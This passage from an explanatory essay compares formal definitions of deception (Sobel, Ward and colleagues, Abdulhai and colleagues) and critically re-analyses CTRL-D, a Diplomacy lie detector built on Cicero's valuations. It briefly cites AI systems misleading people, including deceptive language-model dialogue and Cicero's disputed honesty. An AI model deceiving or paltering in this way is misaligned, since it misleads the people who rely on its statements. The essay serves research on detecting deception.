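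Under this definition, belief also depends on the stakes. Suppose Ben thinks Ana is 70% likely to keep her word. With the payoffs in our table he withdraws, so he counts as believing her. If a betrayal would leave him with −3, he would withdraw only if he were more than 75% sure, so he stays on guard and does not count as believing her, although he is just as confident as before. Ward and colleagues note that a continuous measure of belief might be more precise.

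*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), an earlier paper by the same three authors, defines an incentive to deceive without referring to belief or intent. A sender has an incentive to deceive a receiver about a fact if she influences his decision but could not do so if he saw the fact for himself, and if he acts differently from how he would if he saw it. This definition covers much more than the later one. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that misleads a human as a side effect of trying to make accurate predictions, which the later definition would exclude because the system isn't trying to cause the human's mistake. The paper suggests that a broad definition may suit safety-critical uses, where people need a high standard of truthfulness. An evaluator who wants to know whether somebody meant to mislead needs the narrower definition.

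### Comparing the messages a sender could have sent

In the war game, the receiver knows that one army in ten is weak and that all of them defend, and he makes the best decision he can. He can still be wrong about the army in front of him, and the sender may be able to correct his mistake. An economist might object that nobody is deceived, because the receiver has the odds exactly right. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, the economist Joel Sobel (2019) disagrees with colleagues who take this view and hold that false beliefs cannot arise in a standard equilibrium.

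Sobel's definition compares the beliefs that a message produces with the beliefs that other messages would have produced. Let μ(m) stand for the receiver's beliefs after message m, as a list of probabilities for everything that might be true. The message m is deceptive if the sender could have sent some other message n such that

μ(m) = w·μ(n) + (1 − w)·ρ,

where w is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a set of beliefs that gives the truth no chance at all. (The message n must leave the truth some chance.) In words, the beliefs after m are what we would get by taking the beliefs after n and mixing in pure error.

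Suppose Ben thinks Ana is 80% likely to be reliable if she writes, and 40% likely if she doesn't. If she is Tempted Ana, he gives the truth a probability of 20% after her message and would have given it 60% after silence. Her message is deceptive because his beliefs after it are a mixture of one third his beliefs after silence and two thirds complete certainty that she is reliable. With more than two possibilities, a message is deceptive only if it lowers the probability of the truth by at least as large a factor as that of any other possibility. So a message does not count as deceptive if it makes Ben slightly less sure of the truth but completely rules out another false possibility.

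In the war game, the receiver thinks a defending army is 10% likely to be weak. He would attack if he saw a retreat, so a retreat must make him think the army is at least 50% likely to be weak. The weak sender could have brought him closer to the truth by retreating, so her defence is also deceptive by Sobel's definition.

This result depends on comparing one message with another. We could instead compare the receiver's beliefs with his *prior*, what he believed before any message. He was 90% sure that the army was strong before she defended, and he is still 90% sure afterward, so by that standard she hasn't deceived him. Sobel rejects the prior as a baseline because it would make some messages deceptive even though they didn't influence the receiver's beliefs, and would sometimes leave the sender no way to avoid deceiving him. Also, a sender who revealed part of the truth when she could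 have revealed all of it would not count as deceptive.

Sobel's definition has an odd consequence too. Reliable Ana would deceive Ben by *not* writing, because her message would have brought him closer to the truth. This happens because the definition doesn't depend on her reasons. Sobel deals with the sender's motives separately. He calls her behaviour a *charade* if she would have done better by behaving differently had the receiver known the truth, and a *bluff* if it is also deceptive. The weak sender in the war game is bluffing. If the receiver knew that she was weak, he would attack anyway, and she would do better to retreat. Both Anas' messages are charades, because if Ben knew which Ana he was dealing with, writing to him would cost her 0.1 and change nothing. But only Tempted Ana's message is deceptive, so only she is bluffing. Reliable Ana's silence would not be a charade, so it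 would not be a bluff either.

### Lies that don't deceive and truths that do

For Sobel, whether a statement is a lie depends only on what its words are commonly taken to mean and what the speaker believes. Whether it is deceptive depends on how the listener interprets it, so a statement can be a lie without being deceptive, and vice versa.

Sellers exaggerate the quality of their products, and people who write recommendation letters exaggerate their students' abilities. If readers expect this and discount it correctly, the claims are lies but deceive nobody. Sobel gives another example from work by the economist Vincent Crawford, in which two players with exactly opposed interests are about to move at the same time and one announces what she will do. A rational opponent ignores her, so her announcement doesn't deceive him even if it is a lie. If some opponents believe whatever they hear,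 the same lie deceives them and leaves them worse off. An evaluator therefore needs to know something about the audience to tell whether a lie was deceptive.

A true statement can also deceive, and using one to deceive on purpose is called *paltering*. Tempted Ana could write to Ben, "My soldiers are packing up their tents tonight." This is true because her army is about to attack, but Ben may well take it to mean that the soldiers are going home. People can also deceive without stating anything, as a poker player does by betting heavily on a bad hand.

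The same goes for the trusting Ben described earlier, who withdraws whether or not Ana writes. The tempted Ana's promise to him is a lie meant to deceive him, but if it doesn't change his beliefs either, it isn't deceptive by Sobel's definition.

### Measuring how far a listener was misled

The definitions so far classify messages as either deceptive or not. In *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024) instead propose measuring how deceptive a message is. In their example, Sam is selling a house to Luca. Sam can tell Luca about some of its features, and Luca then decides whether to sign up for a showing. Luca starts with some beliefs about the house and a view of how honest Sam is, which may be wrong. He revises his beliefs after hearing from Sam, then does whatever looks best to him.

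The measure is Luca's *regret*, added up over the conversation:

regret = reward if Luca had acted on his prior beliefs − reward after hearing from Sam.

(The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite order, but its text makes clear that the sign used here is the intended one.) Sam counts as deceptive if the regret is positive, meaning Luca would have been better off never talking to Sam, and as altruistic if it is negative.

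The "reward" can be how well things turn out for Luca, how accurate his beliefs are, or both combined. We can try the first two on Ben, assuming that without a message he would guard and think Ana 40% likely to be reliable. If she is Tempted Ana, he gets 1 instead of 3, so his regret about the outcome is 2. The probability he gives to the truth falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so his regret about his beliefs is 0.4. If she is Reliable Ana, they both withdraw and he gets 6, instead of the 3 he would get by guarding while she attacked. His beliefs also become more accurate, so both kinds of regret are negative. In the war game both are zero, even when the army is weak, because the receiver believes and does what he would have without the message. As with any measure that starts from the prior, a sender who merely keeps someone uninformed does not count as deceptive.

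To see whether these scores match what people mean by deception, Abdulhai and colleagues showed 50 people thirty short interactions each. Ten were about selling a house, ten between a nutritionist and a patient, and ten small talk between colleagues. The participants rated how deceptive each one was from 1 to 5. The table gives the correlation of each score, and of ratings by the language model GPT-4, with the participants' ratings.

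| Conversation | Regret about outcome | Regret about beliefs | Both combined | GPT-4's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

In all three settings, people's ratings followed the listener's beliefs more closely than they followed the outcome. The combined score did best, but the weights on its two parts came from a regression. If that regression was fitted to these same ratings, the combined score was bound to do at least as well as either part. Even this score left much of the variation in people's ratings unexplained, since a correlation of 0.70 accounts for about half of it and a correlation of 0.37 for about a seventh.

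A follow-up with the same lead author focuses on beliefs. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) list the facts that matter to a listener, such as whether a house has a garage, and count how many he gets wrong before and after the conversation. *Belief misalignment* is the increase in this number divided by the number of things the speaker said. They compare it with "deceptive regret", a score that measures only how much the listener's beliefs moved, in any direction, and so differs from the regret in the 2024 paper.

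One of their conversations shows why the direction of a belief change matters. A buyer starts out believing that a house is big and quiet, with a garage, a basement and a backyard. The seller tells him that it has no garage or basement, and after three replies he has all five facts right. His belief misalignment is −2/3, as it should be for an honest seller. But his beliefs changed a good deal along the way, so the other score, which usually runs from 0 to 2.5 for this task, is 2 and makes the seller look deceptive.

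They also give an example of a misleading conversation without any clear falsehood. A customer wants a light laptop with a touchscreen and a long battery life, and the one on offer has none of these. When he asks about the touchscreen, the support agent praises the "vibrant, responsive panel", and he ends up believing that the laptop has everything he asked for. Counting deceptive statements gives a score of zero for this conversation, but measuring belief misalignment detects the deception.

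In a comparison with human ratings of 60 conversations, belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79, against 0.74 for the amount of change in beliefs and 0.61 for a count of false statements. I wouldn't make much of the gap between the first two, which could easily be chance with so few conversations. The amount of change in beliefs also correlated almost as well as belief misalignment, even though it would classify an honest seller as deceptive. Agreement with human ratings is some evidence for a measure, but we also need to test it on cases where we know the right answer.

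### When beliefs and outcomes disagree

Two such cases involve Sam and Luca. Suppose a garage is worth 30 to Luca and a garden is worth 40, but he gets either value only if he goes to the showing. He thinks each is 50% likely, so he expects 35 from going, minus the cost of the trip. In fact, the house has a garden and no garage.

In the first case, the trip costs 30. Without Sam's message, Luca would go and end up with 40 − 30 = 10. Sam truthfully tells him that there is no garage. Luca now expects to get only 20 from going, which is less than the trip costs, so he stays at home and gets nothing. The message leaves him 10 worse off, although it was true and made his beliefs more accurate.

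In the second case, the trip costs 36, so Luca would stay at home if he heard nothing. Sam falsely tells him there is a garage. Luca now expects 50, goes to the showing, and finds only the garden. He ends up with 40 − 36 = 4, so the lie has made him better off.

| | True message: "no garage" | False message: "there is a garage" |
|---|---|---|
| Luca's regret about the outcome | 10 | −4 |
| Probability he gives to the truth | rises from 25% to 50% | falls from 25% to 0 |
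| Deceptive on Sobel's definition | yes, if Sam could have mentioned the garden | yes |
| Deceptive on the 2023 definition | only if Sam wanted him to stay away | yes, if Sam wanted him to come |

Regret about the outcome, used as a measure of deceit, gets both cases backwards. It makes Sam a deceiver for telling the truth and an altruist for telling a lie, even if Sam lied only to sell the house. The measures of belief do better with the lie. Whether the true message is deceptive depends on what Sam was trying to do. If Sam wanted visitors, the message was merely clumsy. If Sam would rather sell to a cousin and mentioned the missing garage to keep Luca away, the message is deceptive under the 2023 definition, even though every word is true. Sam knows there is a garden, while Luca acts as though there were none and would have come if he had known about it.

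Sobel mentions kinder reasons for leaving someone with worse beliefs. A doctor may withhold the details of a terminal illness to spare the patient pain, or someone may deceive a friend to stop him from doing something self-destructive. In both cases the receiver may be better off and still have been deceived.

Value-based measures are useful when the question is about harm, as in consumer protection. Sobel explains that the US Federal Trade Commission calls a practice deceptive only if it both misleads a consumer who is acting reasonably and has a material effect on him. That effect matters to a regulator who wants to prevent losses. Belief-based measures are better for finding out whether a message misled someone, particularly when it contained no false statement or did no damage. But they depend on the listener. Abdulhai and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that belief misalignment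 can be too high if the listener reads too much into a remark, and too low if he is sceptical. A lie that he sees through may score zero, even if the speaker wanted him to believe it.

An evaluator often has to use values because nobody has recorded what the receiver believed. In Diplomacy, for example, no one can see how much France trusted Italy, but a program can estimate what France stood to lose by trusting it. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore build their three measures, bait, switch and edge, from differences in value.

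## Three value comparisons for spotting false offers in Diplomacy

The Diplomacy map has 34 supply centres, and a player who captures 18 of them wins. Each turn, players order their armies and fleets to hold, move, or support another unit. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province usually fails without support, and the nearest unit that could provide support often belongs to another player. Players therefore spend much of the game asking for help and promising it. But only one player can win outright, so alliances tend not to last, and a player who is about to break one has good reason to hide it.

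Wongkamjan and colleagues call their program for spotting false offers CTRL-D, short for "CounTerfactual RL against Deception". RL stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for good results. Cicero, the game-playing AI that CTRL-D relies on, learned to value moves this way.

### From a message to three numbers

Wongkamjan and colleagues explain their method with an example in which Austria and Italy are allies, and Italy has been fighting Turkey for several turns. Austria writes that Turkey is about to attack Serbia, and asks Italy to support the Austrian unit there. Italy can do this from Trieste, but Austria wants Trieste for itself.

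CTRL-D first turns the message into orders using Abstract Meaning Representation, a standard format for recording who does what to whom in a sentence. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, had already trained a parser to convert Diplomacy messages into this format. From Austria's message, CTRL-D extracts a proposal that Italy support an Austrian unit holding in Serbia. It leaves the Italian unit blank because Austria didn't specify one.

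Gaps like this are common. To train the parser, annotators labeled 8,878 utterances from real games. They found no game move in about half, and only 598 contained complete information. The best version of the parser scored 66.6 out of 100 for agreement with the human annotations, compared with 22.8 before any training on Diplomacy messages.

CTRL-D compares the requested and promised actions with two alternatives. The first is the receiver's own plan, sampled from Cicero's policy, which in this example is for Italy to attack Vienna. The second is something the sender might do instead of keeping the promise. Here, Austria might attack Trieste instead of holding in Serbia. The paper gives no rule for choosing the sender's alternative, except that it must differ from the promise.

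Call the receiver i and the sender j. Let â_i and â_j be the actions in the proposal, and a_i and a_j the alternatives. CTRL-D uses Cicero's value function u to compute three differences:

bait = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j)

switch = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j)

edge = u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j).

*Bait* is what the receiver gains by accepting the offer if the sender keeps it. *Switch* is what a receiver who accepts loses if the sender breaks the offer. *Edge* is what a sender who breaks the offer gains because the receiver accepted. Each formula changes one player's action and holds the other's fixed. The names come from scams, in which a swindler offers bait, makes a switch and profits.

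For Austria's offer, bait is about 0.054, switch 0.102 and edge 0.011, in units of Cicero's estimated future reward. So if Austria keeps its word, Italy does slightly better by supporting Serbia than by attacking Vienna. If Italy accepts and Austria attacks Trieste, Italy loses about twice as much as it hoped to gain. Austria's edge is small and unsurprising, since it means only that Austria, if it attacks Trieste, would rather have Italy support Serbia than attack Vienna.

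In the last step, a classifier judges the message. BERT, a language model, turns the message into a long list of numbers called an *embedding*, which captures some of its wording and meaning. CTRL-D adds bait, switch and edge to this list and passes it to a small neural network, which outputs a probability that the message is deceptive. The network learned from players' own labels, so nobody had to decide in advance how large a bait or an edge should count as suspicious.

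### The same numbers for both Anas

Ana asks Ben to withdraw and promises to withdraw too. Ben's alternative is to guard, and Ana's is to attack. The first three rows of the table apply the formulas to the payoffs we gave earlier. The last row adds a comparison that is not part of CTRL-D.

| | Calculation | Tempted Ana | Reliable Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bait | Ben's 6 − 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Switch | Ben's 6 − 1 | 5 | 5 |
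| Edge | Ana's 8 − 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Ana's gain from breaking her word | Ana's 8 − 6, or 8 − 9 | 2 | −1 |

All three of CTRL-D's measures are positive, which is the pattern that Wongkamjan and colleagues associate with an offer that is too good to be true. That seems right for Tempted Ana, who is planning to attack. But Reliable Ana gets exactly the same numbers, and she is planning to withdraw. (This comparison is not in their paper.)

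Bait, switch and edge are the same for both Anas because none of the formulas uses the sender's value when both sides keep the deal. Bait and switch use only Ben's payoffs, which don't depend on which Ana he is dealing with. Edge uses Ana's payoffs, but only for outcomes in which she attacks, and those are also the same for both. The two Anas differ in what they get if both players withdraw, which is 6 for Tempted Ana and 9 for Reliable Ana.

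The project page for Wongkamjan and colleagues' paper describes edge as the benefit the deceiver gains from betrayal, a description that fits the last row. But the formula for edge measures how much Ben's trust is worth to Ana if she betrays him. Reliable Ana would also get 5 more from attacking an empty border than a guarded one, but she would rather not attack.

Switch has a similar limitation. It assumes that Ana breaks her promise and measures how much this would hurt Ben. If CTRL-D instead predicted what Ana would do once Ben had accepted, it would predict that Reliable Ana withdraws, and Ben's loss would be 0. But the formula requires an alternative that differs from the promise, so CTRL-D must compare her promise with a betrayal she has no reason to commit.

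Ben can't use the measures to decide whether to accept the offer either, because they also leave out what he gets if he guards and Ana attacks, which is 3 in our table. If it were 0 because his position was hopeless without a truce, withdrawing would be better for him whatever Ana did. He would get 6 instead of 4 if she withdrew and 1 instead of 0 if she attacked. He could then accept without trusting her at all, but bait, switch and edge would still be 2, 5 and 5.

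The three numbers measure how attractive the offer is, how much a betrayal would hurt Ben, and how useful his trust would be to someone planning to betray him. They don't show whether Ana has decided to betray him.

The two Anas also write the same message, so the classifier receives identical inputs and must give both Anas the same probability. If half of the people in Ana's position were reliable, a program that flagged this message would be wrong half the time, no matter how accurately Cicero valued the moves.

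Adding the last row of the table as a fourth input would distinguish our two Anas, and Cicero's value function could estimate it as it does the others. This input would still be evidence of motive rather than of a plan, and Wongkamjan and colleagues did not test it. But real messages vary more than Ana's, and senders who plan to lie may write differently or make offers at different moments. A classifier could learn these patterns without measuring the sender's plan directly, though it would take experiments to find out whether it does.

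### Lies marked by the players who told them

To train and test a lie detector, researchers need messages whose senders have admitted to lying. They can get these from *Diplomacy*, a data set by Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020), which contains 17,289 messages from twelve games. Senders marked whether each of their messages was true, and receivers marked whether they believed it.

In one game, Russia opens by proposing an alliance to Turkey, then agrees that both should stay out of the Black Sea. Russia marks both messages as lies, and Turkey believes them. In the autumn of the following year, Russia has a fleet in the Black Sea, and Turkey is still politely asking Russia to remove it.

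According to Wongkamjan and colleagues' 2024 paper, Peskov and colleagues told players that someone who lies typically says what they know to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener. The labels are unusually useful for studying intent because they record what senders said about their own purposes at the time. But they depend on players being honest with the researchers and applying the definition in the same way.

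Players marked 842 messages, or about 4.9%, as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted these by keyword. Lies containing a word such as "support", "move" or "attack" went into a group called Deceptive Moves, which had 286 messages. Much smaller groups contained false excuses, pretended loyalty and withheld information, and 459 lies went into "other". Sorting by keyword is crude, but it suggests that most lies in the game are not offers to exchange moves. In one of them, Italy assures Germany that every message it has sent all game was true, which gives Cicero no order to value.

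### The test on 1,000 messages

CTRL-D's training set contained 344 messages, including 59 lies and 28 proposals, for which experts had written out the negotiations by hand. It also contained 1,500 messages that the program had parsed. Wongkamjan and colleagues then tested CTRL-D on 1,000 of the remaining messages, 80 of which were lies.

*Precision* is the share of flagged messages that are lies, and *recall* is the share of lies that the program flags. CTRL-D's precision was 0.950 and its recall was 0.238. Since there were 80 lies, these figures mean that it flagged 19 of them, missed 61, and wrongly flagged one true message.

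They compared it with Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in two versions. In *direct judgment*, Llama received the state of the board, the messages and the orders that Cicero predicted for the sender, and decided whether the sender was being deceptive. In *alignment judgment*, Llama checked each predicted order against the messages, and the program raised an alarm if at least as many orders conflicted with the messages as agreed with them. The counts in this table are calculated from the published rates.

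| Method | Precision | Recall | Lies among flagged messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 | 19 of 20 |
| CTRL-D with hand-corrected parses | 0.960 | 0.300 | 24 of 25 |
| Llama, direct judgment | 0.095 | 0.551 | 43 of 455 |
| Llama, alignment judgment | 0.147 | 0.065 | about 5 of 34 |

Direct judgment caught more than half of the lies, but only by flagging nearly half of all messages. Since 8% of the messages were lies, flagging messages at random would have given a precision of 0.08, slightly below Llama's 0.095. One of its 412 false alarms was a message in which France offered support and asked for some in return. Cicero had predicted that an army in Munich would hold its position, and Llama interpreted this as France attacking Germany.

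The comparison shows that asking a small language model for its opinion isn't enough, but it doesn't show that values are better than words at exposing lies. Llama also received predicted orders from Cicero, and it had no labelled examples, whereas CTRL-D had learned from players' own labels. (The paper's introduction calls Llama a fine-tuned model, but the project page describes zero-shot prompting, which means asking a model to do a task without giving it examples.) A larger or newer language model, or one trained on the same lies, might have done much better.

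People weren't good at spotting lies either. In Peskov and colleagues' games, human receivers detected lies with a precision of 0.252 and a recall of 0.203, according to Wongkamjan and colleagues. An earlier neural network by Peskov's team, which used the conversation so far and the balance of power between the players, had a recall of 0.171. Wongkamjan and colleagues' preprint lists its precision as 0.104 in the text but 0.263 in the table. The published version keeps the table and drops the figure in the text.

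The table is probably right, because it also gives the network an *F1 score* of 0.207. This score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). A precision of 0.263 gives 0.207, but a precision of 0.104 would give only 0.129. Either way, CTRL-D's precision is far higher than the network's.

### How much to trust 19 out of 20

The precision of 0.950 is based on only 20 messages. With 19 of 20 correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 99.9%. For recall, 19 of 80 lies gives an interval of roughly 15% to 35%. These calculations treat the messages as independent, but messages from the same players in the same games are not, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

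The test messages also contained more lies than the full data set, 8% compared with 4.9%. If CTRL-D caught the same share of lies and wrongly flagged the same share of true messages, its precision at the 4.9% rate would be about 0.92. So it's reasonable to say that most messages CTRL-D flagged in these games were lies, but not that a flagged message is 95% certain to be a lie.

CTRL-D's only false alarm was Germany's offer to Russia about Galicia, which we used earlier to separate motive from intent. Germany began by telling Russia that Austria had asked for help pressuring Warsaw and that Germany did not intend to give any. Russia was exposed and Germany had an opportunity, but Germany kept its promise. This is the kind of mistake we would expect from the example of the two Anas.

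Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 had no parsed proposal, so there was no offer from which to calculate bait, switch or edge. According to the preprint, all 41 fell outside the Deceptive Moves group. The parser had made mistakes in the other 20. When Wongkamjan and colleagues corrected these by hand, CTRL-D caught five more lies without adding a false alarm, which raised recall to 0.300 and precision to 0.960. It still missed the other 15, even with the correct proposals.

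In a further test restricted to messages that explicitly propose moves, CTRL-D's recall rose to 0.413 and its precision fell to 0.868. This seems to confirm that it works best on the offers it was built for, but I would be cautious about comparing the result with the main one because the two may come from different sets of messages. At most 39 of the original 80 lies had any parsed proposal, and a recall of 0.413 is impossible with 39 or fewer lies. The figures do fit 33 lies detected out of 80.

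### A detector meant to catch more lies

CTRL-D raises very few false alarms but misses three out of four lies, which is the reverse of what its designers wanted. In the preprint, they write that their goal is "to maximize recall". They wanted a tool that creates *friction*, meaning that it interrupts people and makes them think again before they accept a suspicious offer. For this purpose, some false alarms can be worth having in order to catch more lies.

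The published version drops the phrase about maximizing recall, although the section heading still calls the approach "recall-oriented". The project page presents the aim as high-precision alerts. This is a sensible way to use the resulting program, since people soon learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. But while a player has reason to heed its flags, they can infer almost nothing from the absence of one. In the test, 61 of the 980 unflagged messages (6.2%) were lies, compared with a base rate of 8%.

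Because the classifier outputs a probability, lowering the threshold for flagging a message would presumably catch more lies, but the paper doesn't report how many more false alarms this would cause. In a separate test in the paper, replacing BERT with RoBERTa, a stronger language model of the same kind, raised recall to 0.413 and lowered precision to 0.767, which is consistent with 33 lies among 43 flagged messages. The new version caught 14 more lies but raised nine more false alarms. For a tool meant to make people stop and think, that seems a better trade-off than the main version's.

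### Values, words, or both

In the RoBERTa test, Wongkamjan and colleagues changed only the text embedding, and CTRL-D caught far more lies with the same bait, switch and edge. So the wording of a message matters a great deal to the classifier. An *ablation*, a test in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure the change in its performance, would show how much the values add. The obvious one is to train the same classifier on the text alone. Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report this test in either the preprint or the published version.

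Two preliminary attempts used the values without the text. In the first, the program flagged a message if bait, switch and edge were each above a set threshold, which gave a precision of 0.140 and a recall of 0.429. In the second, it flagged a message if a weighted sum of the three values was high enough, which gave a precision of 0.250 and a recall of 0.214. These recalls don't fit a set of 80 lies (they would fit 14 or 28), so the attempts probably used different messages from the main test.

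Giving Llama the three numbers didn't help either. Its precision was 0.081 and its recall 0.575, so it caught slightly more lies than by direct judgment, but a larger share of its flags were false alarms.

The values may still be useful, because a neural network can learn combinations that a simple threshold can't, such as treating a large edge as suspicious only when the sender also sounds unusually friendly. But we can't credit CTRL-D's precision to counterfactual reasoning, because the program uses values and text together, and the published tests don't show what it would achieve with text alone.

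*PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a later detector that is the nearest thing to the missing comparison, since it used the same data set but made no value calculations. It combines a BERT embedding with features of the language, such as hedging and pronoun use, and simple facts about the game, such as the season and the difference in score between the players. During training, it treats the marked lies as certain and all other messages as unlabelled, which allows for lies that nobody marked.

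They report a *macro* F1 score of 0.60, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding lies and one for recognising true messages. It can't be compared with CTRL-D's published F1 of 0.380, which is for lies only. Recognising true messages is easy because most messages in this data set are true. A program that called every message true would have a macro F1 of about 0.49.

The counts from CTRL-D's first test give a macro F1 of about 0.67. That is higher than PU-Lie's score, which is mildly encouraging for the value calculations. But the two programs had different training sets, and lies were more common among CTRL-D's test messages. I would conclude only that a program can do nearly as well without working out anyone's incentives.

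### The test on Meta's games

For a second test, Wongkamjan and colleagues used a much larger collection that Meta, which built Cicero, had gathered from the website webDiplomacy. It contains 13 million messages from 40,000 games, written by people and by Cicero, whose honesty is disputed. Nobody had marked the lies in these games, so the researchers ran the detectors first and human reviewers then checked the flagged messages.

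CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of the messages, and the reviewers agreed with 72.7% of its flags. Llama's alignment judgment flagged 6.6%, and the reviewers agreed with 28.2% of those. Direct judgment flagged 41.3%, which was too many to check.

CTRL-D's precision of 0.727 is lower than in the first test but still well above Llama's. How reliable this figure is depends on how many flags the reviewers checked, which the paper doesn't report. Eight correct flags out of 11 would give this precision with a confidence interval from about 39% to 94%, while 80 out of 110 would narrow the interval to about 63% to 81%. CTRL-D's recall in this test is unknown because nobody counted the lies among the messages it didn't flag.

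In one example, Russia told Austria that it would move its units back to Ukraine and Sevastopol if Austria left Serbia and sent a fleet to Smyrna. CTRL-D correctly flagged this as a lie, while Llama missed it. In another, Germany described where its armies would go next, called its neighbour trustworthy and suggested that they could share the victory. Llama correctly flagged this as a lie, but CTRL-D missed it because of a parsing error.

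The second test also uses a different standard of truth. In Peskov and colleagues' games, the senders themselves had said which messages were lies. In Meta's games, the reviewers looked for broken commitments by comparing what the sender had promised with the orders the sender finally gave. Wongkamjan and colleagues discuss this difference in their 2024 paper, using an example in which Germany agrees to move to Sweden but instead goes to Denmark to defend itself against France, without telling England. They count this as deception because it leaves England with a false belief that affects its decisions, though they accept that Germany may not have meant to deceive anyone.

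That may be close enough for a player deciding whether to rely on a promise, but not for an evaluator who wants to know about intent. A reviewer who compared Ana's message with her orders would count CTRL-D's flag as correct if Reliable Ana changed her mind and attacked, and as a false alarm if Tempted Ana lost her nerve and withdrew.

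## What the evaluator has to assume and estimate

CTRL-D calculates bait, switch and edge from four combinations of actions, at most one of which actually happens. The evaluator has to assume or estimate the rest: what the sender could have done instead, what the receiver would have done without the message, how far ahead to look, and how much each outcome is worth. A reasonable change to any of these can reverse the verdict.

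### Compared with what?

In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could instead have taken a job that paid the same and pleased his parents, or no job. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3 and pleasing his parents 2, and working subtracts 1. So the job he took is worth 7, the other job 6, and no job 0.

When the alternative is not working, he took the job both for the money and to impress his girlfriend. Not working would be worth 5 if he were certain to get the money anyway, 3 if he were certain to impress her anyway, and 8 if he were certain of both. Only the 8 is more than the 7 that the job he took is worth. When the alternative is the other job, he acted only to impress her. The other job would be worth 9 if she were going to be impressed anyway, but guaranteeing the money would change nothing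 because both jobs pay it. The two answers are compatible because the first explains why he took a job at all and the second explains why he chose this one.

A larger reference set isn't always better. Daniel, a philanthropist, chooses a program that supports five schools and four clinics over one that supports two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic supported is worth 1 to him and running a program costs 1, so the programs are worth 8 and 6, and doing nothing is worth 0. Suppose we compare his choice with both alternatives. If five schools would be supported whatever he chose, he would switch to the other program, which would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. If four clinics would be supported whatever he chose, he would keep his choice, because the other program would be worth only 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. By the test, he intends to support the schools but not the clinics, which seems wrong. Halpern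 and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by comparing his choice only with doing nothing. Doing nothing would be at least as good only if both the schools and the clinics would be supported anyway, so by the test he intends to support both.

But the evaluator can miss a motive if the set of alternatives is too small. Suppose a man can rescue George, or rescue both Tom and Jim and ruin his new shoes. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and the trouble of either rescue subtracts 1. Rescuing George is worth 9 and rescuing the other two is worth 8.5, so he rescues George. If the evaluator compares this choice only with doing nothing, the only motive that appears is saving George. Comparing it with rescuing Tom and Jim shows that the man also acted to save his shoes, because rescuing both men without ruining the shoes would have been worth 19.

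Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing an action with the default, which is often to do nothing, and with what society regards as the right thing to do. They accept that people may disagree about what these alternatives are.

For a message, the obvious default is silence. We found earlier that, compared with staying silent, Tempted Ana writes to make Ben withdraw. Now suppose she could also have made him withdraw with a false warning that someone was marching on his capital, which would reduce her payoff by 0.5 instead of 0.1. The warning is worth 7.5 to her and the promise 7.9. If we compare the promise only with the warning, guaranteeing Ben's withdrawal makes no difference, since he withdraws either way. The comparison shows only that she chose the lie that reduced her payoff less, and an evaluator who relied on it alone would conclude that she wasn't trying to make Ben withdraw.

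The "right thing to do" in her case might be to tell Ben that she is going to attack. He would stay on guard and she would get 2.9. If he were certain to withdraw whatever she said, telling the truth would be worth 7.9, as much as lying. So she lied to get him off the border. This comparison with an honest message explains why she lied. To explain why she wrote at all, the evaluator has to compare her message with silence.

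### Which betrayal?

To calculate switch and edge, an evaluator must also decide what the sender would do instead of keeping the promise. A Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ legal combinations of orders in a single turn, so the evaluator can nearly always find one that would hurt the receiver badly.

Suppose Ana has a third option, which is to raid Ben's capital with every soldier she has. If Ben has withdrawn, the raid leaves him with −4, and it leaves her with 0 because nobody is defending her own land. An evaluator who looks for the most damaging betrayal will now put Ben's possible loss at 6 − (−4) = 10 instead of 5. The figure is the same for both Anas, although neither would ever launch the raid. By this standard, almost any offer that requires the receiver to lower his guard looks dangerous, even if it is honest.

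We could instead assume that the sender does whatever is best for her once the receiver has accepted. Ben's loss is then 5 with Tempted Ana and 0 with Reliable Ana, but we have to know which Ana he faces. If we don't know, we can weight the loss from each action by how likely we think that action is. If we think Ana is 80% likely to withdraw, 15% likely to attack and 5% likely to launch the raid, Ben's expected loss is 0.15 × 5 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.25. So the loss from accepting the same offer can be 0, 1.25, 5 or 10, depending on what we assume about the sender.

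The source of these probabilities also matters. In the Llama tests, for example, Cicero predicted the sender's orders with a policy that ignores dialogue, so its predictions were roughly the orders we would expect if nobody had negotiated. Two honest players who reach an agreement will often change their plans, so a promise that differs from the prediction can mean that the negotiation worked. This may partly explain why Llama raised so many false alarms, though Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute them to its failure to account for the many possible orders players have, which need not be deceptive.

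### Would the receiver have acted differently?

If the plan that CTRL-D samples for the receiver matches what the sender asked for, bait and edge are both zero, because accepting the offer changes nothing. A second sample could give different values for the same message.

The trusting Ben from earlier withdraws whether or not Ana writes, so her message gains her nothing. An evaluator who assumes that he would have stayed on guard without the message will calculate a gain of 5. More generally, if Ana is going to attack and her message has probability q of changing Ben's move from guarding to withdrawing, her expected gain from sending it is 5q.

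An evaluator can estimate q by asking receivers for their plans before anyone talks to them. In a 2024 study of 24 games between people and Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues had the human players enter their intended orders before each round of negotiation and recorded Cicero's plans from its internal logs. They counted a suggestion as successful if the receiver's final orders included the suggested move and the original plan did not.

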